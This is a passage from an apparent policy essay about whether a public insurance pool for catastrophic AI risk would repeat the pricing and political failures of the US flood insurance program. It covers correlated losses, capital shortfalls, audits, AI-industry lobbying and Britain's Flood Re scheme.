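FEMA had millions of houses to assess, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If a detailed inspection cost $5 million a year, it would add 4 percent to a $125 million fee. An AI pool could avoid this failure more easily than the other pricing failures, but it would probably repeat it if officials chose a fee formula because it was simple and hard to dispute.

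### Correlated losses and few contributors

The NFIP has millions of customers and still cannot average out the cost of a hurricane. An AI pool would face a similar problem. A pool of businesses that use AI could have many thousands of contributors, but most would depend on models from the same three companies. A pool of developers would have too few contributors to average out losses.

Leung and colleagues studied 55 kinds of AI threat and concluded that dependence on a few models was the clearest new problem for insurers. Berninger, interviewed in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, Actuarial Review, sees less danger of this, saying that language models do not affect a thousand organizations at once. But Berninger adds that the effect could look similar if AI let an attacker carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a single failure can affect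 many organizations at once without an attacker.

A small pool would be volatile even if its members' risks were independent. The five developers in the earlier example each have a 0.25 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Their pool's expected loss is $625 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $5.6 billion, roughly nine times the expected loss. If 500 companies each had the same chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss would be the same, but the standard deviation would fall to about $560 million. Most of that reduction would disappear if all 500 companies relied on one model.

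The five developers would need 80 years to save $50 billion, before interest. If the disaster came in the tenth year, the pool would have $6.25 billion and need almost $44 billion from elsewhere. Private investors could provide the money in advance, but if they wanted 5 percentage points more than safe bonds pay, $50 billion of capital would cost $2.5 billion a year, four times the expected annual loss.

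A public pool could avoid this cost by borrowing from the Treasury after a disaster, as the NFIP does. Repaying the missing $44 billion over 30 years at 3 percent interest would cost about $2.2 billion a year, or roughly $450 million per developer on top of the usual fee. Large technology companies that survived the disaster financially might manage these payments more easily than homeowners would.

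Adding members can weaken the pool. Trout and colleagues warn that if a single loss can exceed everything else an insurer covers, each new policy may add more catastrophe exposure than premium income. An AI pool is therefore very likely to repeat the NFIP's shortage of capital. Even with accurate fees, it would need a backstop or a limit on payouts.

### How developers differ from homeowners

An AI developer decides how thoroughly to test a model, who can use it and when to release it, and these choices change the hazard itself as well as the damage. Insuring the houses beside a river, by contrast, does not make it flood more often.

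Developers also know more about the danger than an insurer does. A homeowner may know that the street floods, but FEMA can measure the height of the house and its distance from the river. Much of the evidence about an AI model, by contrast, is confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers.

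But developers may not know their own risk very well either. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. A pool would lack both information about the risk and an understanding of it, and more disclosure by companies would help only with the first.

A few expert firms may respond to prices more than households do, since a developer could employ people to compare the cost of each safeguard with the saving on its fee. Florida home buyers did not pay extra for raised houses, even though those houses had lower premiums. There is some encouraging evidence from medicine. American anesthesiologists and their insurers studied past claims together and developed safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000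 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, though better equipment and training could also explain part of the fall.

If companies do respond strongly to price, a bad price would do more harm than it does in flood insurance. A developer that saw no reward for safety might spend its safety money on faster development instead. Even an accurate fee might not be enough, because the companies are racing for customers. For a developer with sales of $30 billion a year, the $150 million saving in the example is less than two days of revenue, and a month's lead over a competitor could easily be worth more. No such pool exists, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would behave.

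### Audits and incident reports

Supporters of AI insurance reply that the risk is hard to see partly because nobody has required companies to reveal it. Besides its incident database, CSIS proposes licensed organizations that would check companies' safety controls. Trout and colleagues would make companies disclose severe incidents and let them report smaller ones anonymously. They would also use safety test results to help set premiums.

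AI companies may have less reason to hide incidents than victims of cyberattacks do. Trout and colleagues point out that publishing how often a model invents facts, for example, doesn't help hackers or expose personal information. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

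Schwarcz and Wolff also favor audits and incident reports, but they think regulators will have to require them. Insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports because people suing their customers could obtain those reports. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, 20 years after California's first law on data breaches.

Tests and incident reports give much more information about common failures than about rare ones. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a dangerous failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.001 percent would still mean 1,000 daily failures. A catastrophe might also depend on an unusual combination of events that no test includes.

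Even so, an audit could correct much of the unfairness in a flat fee without measuring the exact risk. In the earlier example, the riskier developer was four times as dangerous as the safer one. Suppose auditors judged it to be only three times as dangerous, and the pool split the $250 million accordingly. The safer developer would pay $62.5 million and the riskier one $187.5 million, which would cut the subsidy from $75 million to $12.5 million. The auditors could examine confidential evidence and give the pool only a rating. But they would have to repeat the work often, and the pool could not use their ratings to tell whether $250 million was the right total.

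## Political failures an AI pool would be likely to repeat

Even an AI pool that measured its risks well would need Congress to let it charge premiums that reflect them. FEMA can now estimate full-risk flood premiums, but Congress limits how fast it may raise customers' premiums to that level. The proposals for AI pools contain little about political pressure on prices, so any judgment about how likely a pool is to give in to it rests mostly on inference.

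### Why low prices are hard to end

Policyholders notice a bigger bill at once, know who sent it and can easily find others with the same complaint. Taxpayers pay for low premiums years later, in amounts too small for most of them to notice. This imbalance helped undo much of the 2012 flood insurance reform.

The imbalance would be greater for AI. Suppose a pool of five developers should collect $625 million a year, and Congress halved the fees. Each developer would save $62.5 million a year, and five companies can organize more easily than a million homeowners. The expected cost to taxpayers would be $312.5 million a year, or about $2.40 per American household, and they would pay nothing until a disaster happened. If each developer had a 0.25 percent chance a year of causing one, a senator who voted for the cut could serve two full terms with an 86 percent chance that no disaster would happen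 in that time.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies lack the public sympathy that homeowners had when they fought the 2012 Act, but they have much more money. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), though it lobbies on much besides AI.

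Far more money went into the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report from a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its biggest donors. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

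This spending won few close races. The two networks put more than $20 million into one Democratic primary in New York, where the candidate Public First supported lost to someone who also campaigned on AI safety. AI groups then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

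These results suggest that few voters would punish a member of Congress for making AI developers pay full-risk fees. But most voters would never hear about a dispute over the fee formula, and lobbyists would have more influence over it. Halving the fees for the five developers in the example would save them about four times as much in one year as AI super PACs spent on the whole 2026 election.

All five developers would gain from lower fees overall, whatever they thought about regulation, but they might not lobby together. A developer with good safeguards would gain from fees that matched the risk, since its rivals would pay more. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favor AI safety rules became a major source of campaign money.

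### National importance and the threat to leave

AI companies could also argue that a large insurance fee would hurt the country. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's similar argument that a patchwork of state rules gives China an advantage. But the burden of a fee would be modest. A $200 million fee is less than 1 percent of sales for a company that sells $30 billion a year, while an extra $2,000 for flood insurance is more than 3 percent of a $60,000 family income.

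Homeowners can drop flood insurance but can't move their houses to another country, whereas a developer could avoid a fee on each American training run fairly easily by training its models abroad. A fee on sales to American customers would be harder to escape, because a developer that moved would still owe it unless it gave up the American market. A developer's threat to leave might still worry members of Congress whose districts would lose jobs.

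A November 2025 dispute gave some indication of how politicians would react to a request for help. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for financing the company's data centers, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* She meant a guarantee for the money OpenAI was raising, not a promise to pay for harm caused by AI. She withdrew the remark the same day, writing that the word "muddied the point," as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports.

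OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Within two days of the original remark, officials had told reporters that they were not considering the idea (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

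Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was not reassured, and in January 2026 her office listed earlier requests from OpenAI, including a March 2025 letter supporting tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure (Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that technology companies, unlike banks, are not too big to fail.

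The dispute shows that open support for a large AI company was unpopular with both parties. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a disaster, because officials can easily rule out a rescue when nobody needs one. They might also view an insurance guarantee, which pays victims, differently from a guarantee that pays lenders.

### Introductory discounts that never end

The flood program has discounted premiums for houses built before their area had a flood map. Congress expected this discount to fade, but it has lasted more than half a century. An AI pool would have less need for such a discount, because a law could require developers to join and, unlike the owners of existing houses, they are still deciding what to build.

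The backstop that CSIS recommends would begin with no charge for the government's layer, which amounts to a 100 percent discount with no end date. If Congress tried to charge for it later, developers and their investors would see the charge as a new tax on something they had always had for free. A permanent discount is therefore very likely under a free backstop, and much less likely if a pool charges full-risk fees from its first day.

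### Old fees for models already in use

The AI equivalent of a grandfathered rate would let a developer keep paying the old fee for a model already in use after tests show a higher risk. Suppose a developer releases a model that testers think has a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a $50 billion loss, and the pool charges $50 million. Six months later, better tests put the chance at 0.4 percent. The right fee is now $200 million, but the developer keeps paying $50 million for as long as it sells the model.

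A developer can make a model safer after release, for instance by restricting who can use it, and keeping the old fee would take away a financial reason to do so. The developer could still reasonably argue that it should keep the old fee because it followed the rules in force when it released the model. It may also have signed long contracts with customers at prices based on that fee. Homeowners said much the same about new flood maps.

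It could also keep a dangerous model on the market. If a safer replacement had a full-risk fee of $100 million a year, the developer would pay $50 million a year more for it than for the old model.

An AI pool would likely face pressure to grandfather fees because doing so seems fair, but grandfathered fees would probably do less lasting damage than grandfathered rates did in flood insurance. A house can keep such a rate for decades, while AI developers usually replace their models much sooner. The old fees would soon lapse unless developers could transfer them to updated models, so the pool would need a rule for when an updated model counts as new.

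### Limits on yearly increases

The 18 percent cap on premium increases delays full-risk flood premiums but does not usually prevent them, because most flood risks grow slowly. The risk from AI could grow much faster than any such cap would let fees rise. In the table's hypothetical example, a developer's full-risk fee starts at $100 million and grows by 50 percent a year, while the law limits increases to 18 percent.

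| Year | Full-risk fee | Fee under the cap | Share of the full-risk fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| 1 | $150 million | $118 million | 79% |
| 2 | $225 million | $139 million | 62% |
| 3 | $338 million | $164 million | 49% |
| 4 | $506 million | $194 million | 38% |
| 5 | $759 million | $229 million | 30% |

The fee starts at the right level but falls further behind the risk every year. It could catch up only if the risk grew by less than 18 percent a year. The 50 percent growth rate is only an illustration, and better safeguards could slow or reverse that growth.

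A cap on premium increases would appeal to Congress because it costs nothing in the year it passes and makes companies' bills predictable. Large developers could afford sudden increases better than most homeowners can, so the case for protecting them is weaker. Still, some kind of cap is quite likely, and it could do more harm in an AI pool than it has in the NFIP.

### Retreat after the first large bills

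Congress retreated from the 2012 Act once owners began to receive large bills. Many of those owners were victims of Hurricane Sandy, which made the premium increases look cruel.

In an AI risk pool, developers would pay the fees and the victims would usually be other people, so the public would probably want developers to pay more after a disaster. Congress would be more likely to cut the fees after ten years without a disaster, when the companies could complain that they had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for nothing.

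The politics would change if the pool also covered businesses that use AI. Suppose a six-employee accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns and pays the pool $600 a year. The pool then finds that the full-risk premium is $1,800. The owner did not build the model, may not be able to check it and has no staff to negotiate with the pool. Thousands of firms would receive similar bills, and every member of Congress would have some of those firms in their district.

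These firms could oppose higher prices as homeowners did in 2013. AI developers could join them, as real estate agents joined homeowners, because higher prices would put off buyers. A sudden retreat from higher prices is therefore likely if small firms pay into the pool directly and less likely if only large developers do. Congress could give small firms aid based on their size or income instead of holding down the price for everyone.

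### Forgiven debt and short renewals

If an AI pool borrowed from the Treasury, Congress could end up cancelling part of the debt, as it did for the NFIP in 2017. In the earlier example, a pool of five developers had to borrow almost $44 billion after a disaster in its tenth year. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would each have to pay about $560 million a year for 30 years because of a rival's accident.

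AI companies repaying the pool's debt could fairly object that they had not caused the loss, and they would add that the payments were holding back American AI. But cancelling the debt would look much like the bailout that officials ruled out in 2025. Congress might prefer less visible help, such as a lower interest rate or more time to repay, so partial forgiveness seems more likely than full cancellation.

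Congress would very likely pass short renewals if the pool's legal authority had an expiry date. Suppose developers needed coverage from the pool before they could sell a new model. If the authority lapsed, they would have to stop releasing models unless Congress waived the rule. Almost everyone would then want a quick extension, and few would want to delay it to argue about fees. The same thing happens with the NFIP when a lapse threatens home sales. Permanent authority would avoid this problem but give Congress fewer occasions to correct the pool's prices.

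### Flood Re in Britain

The British government and the insurance industry tried to prevent some of these failures when they set up Flood Re, a pool for homes at high risk of flooding that opened in 2016. A family buys ordinary home insurance, and the insurer can pass the flood part of the policy to Flood Re for a fixed premium. Flood Re then pays the flood claims. The premium depends on the home's council tax band, a category based on property value, and not on its flood risk.

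Flood Re deliberately sets its premiums too low and makes up the difference with a yearly levy on household insurers, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). The table compares Flood Re with the NFIP.

| Question | Flood Re | NFIP |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the discounts? | Household insurers, through a £160 million yearly levy | Other customers, and taxpayers when Congress pays off or cancels debt |
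| Do new homes qualify for coverage? | No, not if built since January 2009 | Yes, in communities that have joined |
| How much can it pay in a bad year? | Up to £3.2 billion | No fixed total, but borrowing stops at $30.425 billion |
| When does it end? | 2039 | No planned end, though Congress must keep renewing it |

The scheme has made insurance much cheaper for its customers. The average quote for a household that had already made a flood claim fell from about £4,400 before the scheme began to about £1,316 by March 2026.

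Flood Re is also in good financial condition. It made a profit of £48.8 million in the year to March 2026 and held about £1.07 billion in investments and cash. In a year with £3.2 billion of claims, it would bear about £347 million itself, and its reinsurance, which includes a catastrophe bond, would cover the rest. But its claims in the year to March 2026 were among the lowest since it began, and it has never had to pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

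### Setting prices outside the legislature

Political pressure on prices may be weaker when legislators do not vote on them. FEMA introduced its new pricing method in 2021 under existing powers. Flood Re also did not need a new law to raise premiums for homes in the highest council tax band in October 2025 and in the next two bands in April 2026, though it informed the responsible minister.

In both countries, however, elected politicians had already limited what the pool could charge. British regulations from 2015 cap each of Flood Re's premiums and raise the caps only in line with consumer prices, but its claims costs have risen faster. Premiums in the three highest bands have now reached their caps, so Flood Re cannot charge more in those bands unless the rules change.

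An AI pool could let an independent agency set each developer's fee from confidential audits. Congress would stay out of routine decisions, and its members could blame the agency for unpopular increases. But Congress could overrule the agency with a single clause in a spending bill, as it overruled FEMA in January 2014 to protect grandfathered rates.

### Paying for discounts in the open

If a government wants some customers to pay less than the full price, it can give the pool the difference each year from its budget. The discount then has a known cost, which the government has to weigh against other uses of the money.

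Flood Re's levy comes to about £450 for each of the pool's 353,000 policies, so anyone can see roughly how large the subsidy is. Publishing the costs has also made it easier to see who benefits. Flood Re (2026) reported in July that it had been spending more on repairs to homes in the top two tax bands, which contain less than 4 percent of British homes, than on homes in the bottom two, which contain about 45 percent. At the same time, it announced that it would cut the contents-only premium for homes in the bottom two bands from £52 to £25 in April 2027, and that it would introduce discounts for more flood-resistant homes.

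The levy comes from insurers, though, rather than the government's budget, and they presumably pass it on to their customers, who may not know it exists. The government and Flood Re agreed to fix the present amount for three years, so it is also reviewed less often than ordinary public spending.

The 1968 flood law provided for open Treasury payments to cover discounted premiums, but the payments stopped in 1978 while the discounts continued. A law on AI could guard against this by automatically ending any discount in a year when Congress did not pay for it. Congress would then have to choose openly between funding the discount and letting it end, but a later Congress facing angry small businesses could repeal the rule and leave the pool to absorb the cost.

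### Fixing an end date

Few countries set a firm end date for their support of disaster insurance, as Insurance Journal's *How the UK Is Keeping Flood Insurance Affordable* (2026) points out. The UK's Flood Re has one, so its managers must plan for a market in which premiums reflect risk. They are developing certificates that would rate how well a home can withstand a flood, so that insurers can reward owners who protect their property.

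But more homes have come to depend on the scheme. According to Flood Re, the number of policies rose by 20 percent in 2024–25 and by another 2 percent the following year. Flood Re believes that if it closed today, many of these households would face much higher premiums or might not find insurance. Unless that changes, hundreds of thousands of families could face large premium increases at about the same time in 2039, as American homeowners did in 2013.

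Flood Re's planned closure in 2039 has already come under some pressure. Insurance Journal reported in May 2026 that the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, thought the plan was creating uncertainty in the insurance market. The committee wants a public decision on Flood Re's future within five years. The July 2026 reforms kept the closure date.

Flood Re's other limit, the exclusion of newer homes, is meant to avoid rewarding building on floodplains. The government said it had no plans to change this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Property*, but requests to widen the scheme continue. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, a member asked whether it should cover newer homes, larger blocks of flats and buildings that contain small businesses (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Propertymark, a body for property agents, wants it to cover landlords, leaseholders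 and small firms, according to its article *Flood Re reforms will reshape premiums and reward resilient homes*. An AI pool that began with a few large developers could face similar requests from their customers.

For AI, a gradual fee increase would be safer than a single end date, which Congress can extend with a short amendment. The terrorism insurance program, created in 2002 to last three years, is still running. The law could instead require developers to pay 20 percent of the full-risk fee in the first year, 40 percent in the second and the full amount by the fifth, so that no single year brings a huge increase. Congress could still cancel the later steps, much as it cancelled the five-year phase-out of grandfathered rates in 2014.

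### Making the industry repay

A law could also require developers to repay whatever the government spent on a disaster. The NFIP has the same duty, but taxpayers have covered part of its debt, and customers can avoid paying the rest by dropping their coverage. An AI law could make each company liable for a fixed share of the losses that occurred while it was a member, even if it later left the pool or stopped training models.

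This promise would be weakest just after a disaster, when AI developers might have lost customers and investors, and members of Congress might fear making things worse.

Flood Re relies less on promises of this kind. It collects its levy every year, limits its total payout and buys reinsurance, so most of the money would already be in place or under contract when a flood came. An AI pool could copy this by making developers deposit part of their possible share in advance. Congress would find it harder to return money already deposited than to forgive money that companies still owed. But developers might ask for lower fees once the fund was large, and Congress could still return the deposits. It did something similar in 2014, when it ordered refunds for flood insurance customers who had already paid higher premiums.
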